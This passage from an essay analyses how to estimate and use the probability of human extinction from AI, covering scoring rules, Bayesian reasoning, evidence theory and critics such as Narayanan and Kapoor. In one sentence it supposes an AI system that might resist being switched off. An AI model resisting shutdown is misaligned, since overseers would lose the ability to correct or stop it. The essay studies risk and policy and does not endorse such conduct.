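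The same argument applies to low estimates. A forecaster, H, who rounds every probability below 1% down to zero has an average Brier score that is worse than F's by ε³/3, the same difference as for G. The log score is stricter, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But a forecaster can avoid this by saying "one in a million", with no noticeable penalty until a rare event happens. While 300 uneventful forecasts are decent evidence against a probability of 1%, it would take about three million to give equally strong support to a figure as low as one in a million. So an excellent record on other questions cannot vindicate a p(doom) of 0.01% any more than one of 10%.

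Some researchers have tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. The method assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way of guessing what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for human extinction from AI, because there is little evidence for forecasters to find and they can now start from the published results of earlier tournaments, so their estimates could converge without becoming more accurate.

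### Do the estimates lean upwards?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Professional forecasters overlap with the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't establish the size of the error. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but set these aside because the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be right about who has to persuade whom, but whether an estimate is too high depends on the biases in both directions.

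Their other argument concerns incentives. Because the log score punishes underestimates so severely, they say, a forecaster who is unsure between several probabilities should report the higher end of the range. This is wrong as it stands. Suppose the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible, weighted by how likely each seems, is m. The expected log score from reporting q is

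m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q equals m. Reporting anything above the average lowers the expected score, just as reporting anything below it does. The Brier score has the same property, and statisticians call such rules "proper". In a footnote Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the incentive is to report the mean, but suggest that the median may better match what we intuitively mean by someone's true belief.

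The median and the mean can be far apart. For the developer whose beliefs about SketchyBot followed Beta(0.1, 1.9), the median monthly rate of disaster was below 0.1% while the mean was 5%. If a hundred developers with exactly these beliefs, all well calibrated, each ran a different system for a month, we should expect about five disasters, whereas going by the median we would expect practically none. Expected loss is the harm multiplied by the mean, so a scoring rule that elicits the mean gives the number needed to calculate it.

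The mean does have a weakness that helps their case, because it depends heavily on a single credence. About 85% of that 5% comes from the developer's roughly one-in-seven credence that the rate is above 10% a month. If the developer halved that credence, the estimate would fall by about 40%. With AI, the credence that matters most is the one people give to the most alarming theory, which is also the one with the least evidence to constrain it.

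### What they want governments to do

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, adopt policies that would help even if the extinction risk were negligible, and respond faster when new evidence arrives. They would still use forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs or its scores on realistic tasks, because these can be checked soon enough to show who forecasts well. Even these forecasts can mislead if the milestone is poorly defined. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but pointed out that the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

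In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call this programme resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. It includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report incidents and research into how criminals actually use AI. They call these "no regret" policies. They oppose nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, and that a defence that relies on controlling a few developers fails if one of them does. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they warn that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures.

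Much of the list appeals to people who disagree with them about superintelligence. Kapoor and members of the opposing camp found enough overlap to write *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) together. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), also assume that governments can justify some preparation despite substantial uncertainty.

The history of pandemic preparation suggests that sound estimates are not enough to make governments act. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recall a report from 2019, just before Covid-19, which warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments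 ignored most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value calculations for pandemics and agree that society spends far too little on protection against catastrophes, but they disagree with the AI safety movement about extending the method to extinction by AI. The history is also a problem for their own programme, which depends on governments investing in resilience before a disaster. Governments had sound evidence for doing so with pandemics and largely didn't.

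### Prophecies, and harms people can already see

Véliz objects to prediction more broadly. In her book *Prophecy* (2026), she argues that AI forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless", according to The Irish Times. But the two sets of forecasts she compares differ partly because they cover different outcomes and end a century apart. She also thinks the lower set is probably nearer the truth, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that we are clueless.

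Her more distinctive argument is that forecasts change what happens. An asteroid follows the same course whatever astronomers announce, but a forecast about AI may frighten people into doing nothing, or into handing power to whoever promises to protect them. Harford retells her story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. When asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. A p(doom) from someone who sells AI, or who raises money to make it safe, may likewise serve some purpose besides accuracy. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is too high or too low. People who act on a warning can also prevent the disaster it describes.

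Other critics rank AI's harms by how visible they are. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but object to putting them first by multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by countless future generations. They argue that the result will outweigh any present injustice. They add that forecasters favour dangers with short causal chains. Human rights abuses could erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat, which Müller and Spielkamp consider about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. The point about short chains deserves more attention than it gets. The objection about future generations applies only to people who include those generations in their calculations, and many who fear AI are worried about people alive now.

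El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, presents the ranking in a table that places the "observable" risks of job losses, bias and concentrated power above the "speculative" risks of misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement by machines. El Louadi argues that sixty years without one should make us more sceptical that one is near.

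Those sixty years are weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of them no machine could do AI research. As with SketchyBot, a safe period is informative only if it tested the danger. The evidence has also changed since the paper appeared. By August 2026 Fist and Khan judged that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research had empirical support, although they were less sure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) has become dated for the same reason. It ranked existential risk below more urgent harms partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of a human technician, which left plenty of time. A ranking based on what people have observed so far can change within a year, and preparations may take longer.

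The line between the two groups is not very clean either. El Louadi's entry for job losses, "300M+ jobs at risk", is a projection. The AI Futures Project rejects treating speculative risks as a separate, low-priority category. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) offers a better way to sort risks, by examining each route to catastrophe and asking what would block it. It points out that a nuclear war started with AI's help would be unthinkable even if it left survivors, so a government need not settle the odds of extinction before protecting its nuclear weapons.

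### Uncertainty about the restrictions

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that uncertainty about the risk also applies to their own policy claims. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether good policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, because we can often tell that a measure makes something more dangerous without knowing how dangerous it was to begin with, just as we can tell that worn brakes make accidents more likely without knowing the accident rate.

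But this works only if a measure has the same direction of effect whichever theory is true. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists some policies, including open releases and more competition, that it says would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends pursuing these cautiously while staying ready to change course. That may be sensible, but the policies are not robust in the essay's sense of being at least harmless if the key assumptions turn out wrong. Recommending them therefore depends on judging the normal-technology theory likely enough to justify the risk.

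A government that refuses to use a probability may still act as if it had one. Suppose a restriction costs £1 billion and would prevent £200 billion of damage if the danger is real. If officials care only about costs and benefits, rejecting it makes sense only if they think the probability of the danger is below 0.5%. They may have other reasons. A legislature can reject the restriction because it violates people's rights, without estimating any probability, and the argument from legitimacy applies to that kind of decision. But officials who reject it because the risk is "too speculative" have made a judgment about its likelihood without defending it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving such a figure. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the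 label, which would put the boundary near 0.015%.

Another reader of the essay raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, but people quote p(doom) without saying which policies they assume. For an asteroid, the baseline is the path astronomers calculate it will take if nobody interferes. For climate change, scientists can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such obvious baseline, since there would be no AI without human activity, and companies work on making it controllable anyway because customers want products that do as they are told.

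A forecaster might, for example, expect a 30% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate strictly. If the forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance of strict regulation, their p(doom) is 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). A minister who hears only the 10% does not learn that, by the forecaster's estimates, strict regulation would cut the risk by 25 percentage points. The published figure also falls as the forecaster becomes more confident that governments will act, which makes the case for acting look weaker.

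The reader concluded that this makes probabilities of AI extinction entirely useless for policy. That goes too far, because a forecaster can give one probability for a world with a particular law and another for a world without it, and neither has to assume that no safety work is done. Hubinger's 10% was not part of such a pair, and neither were the other figures that caused the controversy in September 2026.

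## The view that a considered probability is enough to act on

On the Bayesian view, a government has most of what it needs to decide on a law once a forecaster has estimated the probability of catastrophe with and without it. Bayesians weigh such probabilities against costs and benefits, and revise them as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project takes roughly this position. Bayesians don't wait for a validated model, because rejecting a precaution also implies a judgment about the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price notes that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested. People still have to work with them whenever doing nothing is an option.

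For a single decision, it makes no difference how much of the probability comes from chance and how much from ignorance. Suppose a minister must decide today whether to license an AI system for one use, and a disaster would cost £100 billion. If there is a known 10% chance of disaster, the expected loss is £10 billion. If the minister instead gives 10% credence to a theory on which disaster is certain and 90% to a theory on which it can't happen, the expected loss is 0.1 × £100 billion + 0.9 × £0, which is also £10 billion. With any number of theories, the expected loss is

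L × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …),

where L is the loss, each w is the credence in a theory and each p is the probability of disaster if that theory is true. The sum in brackets is the total probability of disaster, and nothing else about the theories affects the result. A safeguard that costs £2 billion and halves the chance of disaster is worth buying in both of the minister's cases, because it saves £5 billion on average.

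As with SketchyBot, the mix matters again if the minister can license the system for a second year or wait for a test. The calculation also assumes that a loss twice as large is twice as bad, which people who are especially averse to catastrophe would reject.

### Coherent beliefs and well-founded ones

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that a one-off event can have a probability, though some critics deny this. Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that percentages only refine what people already say in words. Most of us would call it very unlikely that humans will reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, although reaching Andromeda would take entirely new physics. Percentages can express that difference. They also reduce misunderstanding.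 Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, reported that 23 NATO officers attached very different percentages to the same phrases about likelihood.

A percentage can be informative even when there are no similar cases to count. In December 2021 an article in *Foreign Policy* said Russia probably wouldn't invade Ukraine, and in early February 2022 an Al Jazeera article said flatly that it would not. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success proves little, and these forecasters had a deadline and visible troop movements to go on, while people estimating the chance of extinction by AI have neither.

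Alexander also denies that a probability has to show how much the person giving it knows. The right probability for heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unidentified process whose outcomes a stranger has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". On this account, 50% describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. This is reasonable for one toss but not for several, as the example of the fixed coin showed.

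He goes further and says that a person who knew nothing about AI's ability to destroy the world should say 50%. But that figure depends on how the possibilities are divided. By the same reasoning, an equally ignorant person who considered three possibilities (extinction, permanent loss of control without extinction, and neither) would give extinction only a third. His case doesn't rest on total ignorance, though, because everyone knows something relevant, such as that past technologies haven't destroyed the world.

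Bayesians also argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Their best-known argument goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that a claim is true and 51% confident that it is false. This person should regard 51 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and for another that pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.02 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

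Beliefs that break the rules of probability always allow a Dutch book. A converse theorem shows that beliefs that obey the rules never do, as long as the bets are of a suitably restricted kind. People can of course refuse to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a bookmaker could equally take the other side of the bets and hand the incoherent person a certain profit. So the argument works better as a demonstration of inconsistency than as a warning about money. (Bets on extinction need some adjustment, because no winner could collect. Ignoring interest, someone with a 10% credence in extinction would think it fair to receive £90 now and repay £100 if humanity survives.)

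The argument does not show that any particular credence is well founded. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecasters, who give an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, are coherent as long as they give 20% to no landing. A p(doom) of 10% or of one in a million can be coherent in the same way. Coherence concerns only how a person's beliefs fit together, so choosing between these figures requires evidence and judgment.

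### A contradiction that words would have hidden

Coherence becomes more useful when someone states several probabilities. One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, from the forecasting community, gives the example of a sceptic who puts extinction by AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack carried out with AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and the pessimist 80%. If it happened, the sceptic's estimate of extinction would rise to one in a thousand and the pessimist's to 10.2%. The size of each change is supposed to reflect how much the attack would surprise them.

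The pessimist's numbers are consistent. The 80% chance of an attack, which would raise the estimate to 10.2%, accounts for 8.16 percentage points of the original 10%. The remaining 1.84 points come from the 20% chance of no attack, so the estimate has to fall to 9.2% if no attack comes.

The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. The probability of extinction after an attack is

P(extinction given attack) = P(extinction and attack) / P(attack).

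Extinction together with an attack can't be more probable than extinction alone, so the result is at most P(extinction) / P(attack), which is 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. Even that figure assumes that extinction never happens without such an attack. To arrive at one in a thousand, the sceptic would have had to start at one in 100,000 or higher, at least ten times the stated estimate. (The reply describes the sceptic's change as tenfold, but it is a thousandfold. A sceptic who started at one in 10,000 would have made a tenfold change and stayed consistent.)

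The slip is a better argument for stating probabilities than the one the example was meant to give. If the sceptic had called extinction "negligible" and an attack "unlikely", and had promised to be "much more concerned" after one, nobody could have found the contradiction. The sceptic must now raise the estimate of extinction, lower the estimate of an attack or plan to worry less after one, but coherence alone doesn't determine which.

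A sceptic's original estimate should have allowed for the possibility that their whole picture of AI was wrong, since they could have foreseen that possibility. This answers the objection that they could abandon their old figures after the attack because it would have shown that picture to be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

That allowance can be far larger than the risk somebody has calculated, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that some argument about its probability is sound. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

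P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A scientific report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, because it can't fully allow for its own mistakes. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total probability. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, which hardly affects the total.

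The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and papers can be wrong without being bad enough to retract. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 the physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

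The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before it began operating, critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists investigated and concluded that there was no significant risk. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 0.000015%. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster *given a flaw* has to be below 0.15%.

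This limit is almost the same whether the physicists calculate a probability of one in a trillion or exactly zero. The authors thought it too bold to assume a figure below 0.15% without further argument, and wanted more work on the question before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

An earlier accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, had already operated for five years with a flawed safety argument. Its safety report relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. The physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and still obtained a risk below one in a trillion per year. The original report had put the risk below two in a billion.

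The Brookhaven case therefore also counts against pessimism about the 0.15% figure. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and some flaws make no difference to safety. A reader who thinks most flaws are of this kind could reasonably put the probability of disaster given a flaw quite low, though it is hard to say how low.

Several independent arguments can reduce the problem. The collider's physicists first argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, so similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If it could shed its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or be a kind that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each of these arguments had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the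 others, all three would fail one time in a million. If they share a mistaken theory, the chance that all three fail is higher, much as it is when two copies of SketchyBot share a flaw.

The formula affects extreme estimates most, in both directions. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of extinction by AI, but they see a 20% chance that the argument is unsound and would say 5% in that case, they should report about 80% (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5%). An estimate near 10% barely changes if the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, but arguments about superintelligence are far less secure than arguments about particle collisions. If someone has only 50% confidence in an argument that yields 10%, and would otherwise say 1%, the total is 5.5%. That total depends partly on the 1%, which the argument does not support.

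So the formula does not show that a p(doom) of 10% is right. It does more to undermine confident reassurance, because an estimate as low as one in a million requires near-certainty that the reasons for expecting safety are sound, or else a very low probability of disaster if they aren't. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that the same reasoning could forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is safe. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. That answer doesn't apply to building a system that might resist being switched off, although holding AI back is also dangerous if AI could prevent other disasters.

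### How low the bar should be

Price proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar" for the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Six months before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied its booster rockets, warned managers that rubber seals in the boosters could fail and kill the crew. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether they wanted to wait until April. The company's managers overruled the engineers. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. NASA's management said its target had been no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches,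 but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, which he estimates at one per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species from AI. With eight billion people at stake, a risk of that size amounts to 800 expected deaths, close to the 1,000 in the collider example. By comparison, NASA's target for the shuttle allowed 0.00007 expected deaths per launch.

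People remember *Challenger* because the engineers were right. A fair test of the rule would also count the times engineers raised alarms about launches that then went well. Boisjoly's team also had data on the parts they were worried about, while researchers who fear superintelligence are warning about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Price acknowledges that the engineers' expertise was unusually clear-cut, but he thinks the probabilities in the two cases differ in quality only by degree.

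Price also argues that people who want to set an existential risk aside must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want restrictions. Price's comparison with criminal trials shows how both positions can be right. Prosecutors bear the burden because convicting an innocent person is a grave error, and a similar concern for liberty could protect developers from needless restrictions. A low standard of proof is easier to defend for investigating a danger, where a false alarm wastes researchers' time, than for banning a technology, where a false alarm could do much more harm.

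The mathematician Tim Gowers applied the low bar to his own time when he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. A relative cut of 0.1% in the risk would save far fewer expected lives, about 820,000 if the risk were 10% and about 82,000 if it were 1%.

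If the 0.1% is read as percentage points, the calculation doesn't require knowing p(doom), because a fall from 30% to 29.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 1% to 0.9%. But it requires an estimate of how much the mathematicians would achieve, and Gowers offers 0.1% only as a supposition. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute, admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term. Safety research might even raise the risk if it helped companies build stronger systems sooner.

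### Pascal's wager and the sceptic's own estimate

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous harm reminds many people of Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it rational to believe in God. In a more recent version, Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a vast benefit in return. The stranger can always promise enough to make the expected value of paying positive, however little you trust them.

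In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor find similar reasoning in the AI safety community, particularly among people who count the future lives that extinction would prevent. They add that the expected loss of life is vast even if future generations are left out. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify far higher spending on prevention and perhaps stopping AI development. They consider it unwise to base such large decisions on so little evidence. But they don't deny that a sound estimate could justify major action, and they write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority.

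The usual reply is that nobody is relying on a tiny probability. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people working in AI safety how likely extinction was within a decade and getting answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Its own estimate is about 1%, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people reason about 1% chances all the time. Price also says the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny.

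This is true of the people who are worried, but whether they should act depends on the probability that their action will make a difference. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether humanity survives, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of extinction is 50%, but paying would still be foolish because the stranger almost certainly can't control the coin. Similarly, a high p(doom) doesn't show that a particular donation or career is worthwhile. A government that can restrict AI development is in a much better position to use the reply.

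People also can't simply adopt someone else's probability. A mugger who claims a 10% chance of having magical powers hasn't given anyone a reason to believe it. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a billion can't justify expensive precautions by citing Hinton's estimate of 10%, because they think Hinton is wrong.

Such a low estimate may be hard to defend, though. Suppose a sceptic gives some credence, w, to the view that the worried experts are right and the risk is 10%. The sceptic's overall estimate must then be at least 0.1 × w. For that estimate to be one in a million, w can't exceed one in 100,000, and for it to be one in a billion, w can't exceed one in 100 million. We can be that sure that a stranger in an alley has no magical powers, because everything known about physics counts against it. It is much harder to be that sure about AI, because leading researchers disagree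 and no accepted theory rules the danger out. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the experts are guessing is a good reason to give their figures less weight, but it doesn't justify a weight as low as one in 100,000.

Even if the sceptic sticks to one in a million, the risk is large enough to deserve some attention, according to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and the failure hardly ever causes a fatal crash, yet pilots practise for it throughout their careers. The chance of a planet-killing asteroid impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and astronomers still look for such asteroids. The post also shows the difficulty with ignoring every risk below some threshold. If a 1% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk in any given hour is about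 one in nine million. Someone who ignored anything below one in a million would ignore the risk in each hour, and so the risk over the whole decade.

A commenter on the post would ask how well supported a tiny probability is, however small. If astronomers' models implied that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, we could accept the figure. An invented figure could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and is most likely to be too high when it makes a project look very good. Suppose the true benefits of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess at a project's true benefit is its estimated benefit divided by 101 (1² + 10²), so a project that appears to be worth 20 is worth about 0.2 on average. A considered probability should already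 include this kind of correction.

After making that correction, a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million can attribute at most about 8,000 expected deaths to AI, counting only people alive today. That could justify some research and monitoring. It could not support Gowers's figure of eight million, which requires cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a thousand times more than the sceptic's whole risk. The sceptic could reach a larger total by counting future generations, but the case would then depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of lives, and no one could defend it by replying that the probabilities are not tiny.

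## The view that ignorance should be stated separately from probability

Scott Alexander advised people to ask how much evidence lies behind a probability if they want to know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests how to ask. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers need not add up to 100%. The remainder is ignorance, which Lohn thinks makes up most of the uncertainty about AI.

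### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence in favour of rolling a star, called the Belief in a star in evidence theory, is 1/6. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have a star, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you need a probability, you might reason that the hidden faces are probably similar to the three you have seen, which gives 1/3.

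Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed evidence theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Shafer illustrates it in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* with a witness, Betty, who says that a tree has fallen on his car. If witnesses like Betty are reliable 90% of the time, he has 90% Belief that a tree fell. The other 10% is ignorance, not Belief that no tree fell, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

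The theory also spares people from inventing probabilities. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe an expert who gives a 30% probability that component A caused a system to fail, and who knows nothing about the only other possible causes, components B and C. With ordinary probabilities, the expert must divide the remaining 70% between B and C, usually by defaulting to 35% each. That is a very precise claim from someone who knows nothing about either component. In evidence theory, the expert can assign the 70% to "B or C" without dividing it.

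Lohn writes an expert's view of AI as a triplet, [C, N, I], whose values add up to 1. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is their certainty that there won't be one, and I is their ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is 1 − N, or C + I. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. When I is zero, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

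### What a probability of 25% could mean

In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn points out that the 25% could express very different opinions. One expert might know everything relevant and consider catastrophe mostly implausible, while another might know almost nothing. A third might use "25%" to mean Belief, and have no evidence against catastrophe. Mathematically, the two groups could even have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

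| Opinion | Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula, C/(C + N) | Probability if ignorance is split evenly, C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (possible reading) | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned group (possible reading) | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
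| Expert who knows almost nothing | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Expert who says "25%" but means Belief | [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

If the top two rows were right, the groups would agree about the case for expecting catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Lohn doesn't claim that they think this way. He expects their Beliefs to differ, because the concerned group was swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would show how much their Beliefs differ.

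The table also shows a problem with the formula C/(C + N). It leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that whatever the expert doesn't know would turn out like the little they do know. That is reasonable for the die, if nobody chose which faces to show. But [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is like a die with a thousand faces of which you have seen four, and evidence about AI is not a random sample of anything. Splitting the ignorance evenly is no less arbitrary, and it raises this expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%. It raises the sceptics' probability from 0.1% to 25%, which is hard to reconcile with what they said. If an expert has no evidence against catastrophe, C/(C + N) gives 100% however weak the evidence for it, even for [0.001, 0, 0.999].

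In a footnote, Lohn suggests that ignorance effectively works like a prior probability of 50%, meaning the probability someone starts with before considering the evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a long-standing critic of evidence theory, gives a conversion that makes the prior explicit. Following Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, a triplet multiplies the prior odds of catastrophe by

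(C + I)/(N + I).

For the expert who knows almost nothing, this is 0.997/0.999, or 0.998. Someone who started at 50% would end at 49.95%, and someone who started at 10%, at 9.98%. On this conversion, if such an expert gave an estimate of 25%, it would have to come almost entirely from the opinion they started with rather than from the evidence.

Plausibility is easy to misread too. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy. But a Plausibility near 100% requires only a lack of evidence against a claim, so people who know less will tend to report higher figures. Someone who has never considered the matter could give 100% Plausibility both to AI causing human extinction and to AI preventing an extinction that would otherwise have happened. Many far-fetched scenarios would score just as highly. A government could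 learn more from a rise in Belief, which requires new evidence for the claim.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert says 15% and another says 20%, and both claim to have no ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Lohn describes two rules for combining them, both of which start by multiplying the experts' numbers:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
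- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.29 and scales up the rest so that it totals 1. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, and Belief in no catastrophe becomes 0.68/0.71, or 95.8%. Ron Yager's rule instead counts the 0.29 as ignorance. The combined triplet is then [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], which gives catastrophe a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule suits cases where the contradictory combinations can't occur, while Yager's suits cases where a contradiction suggests that the experts know less than they think.

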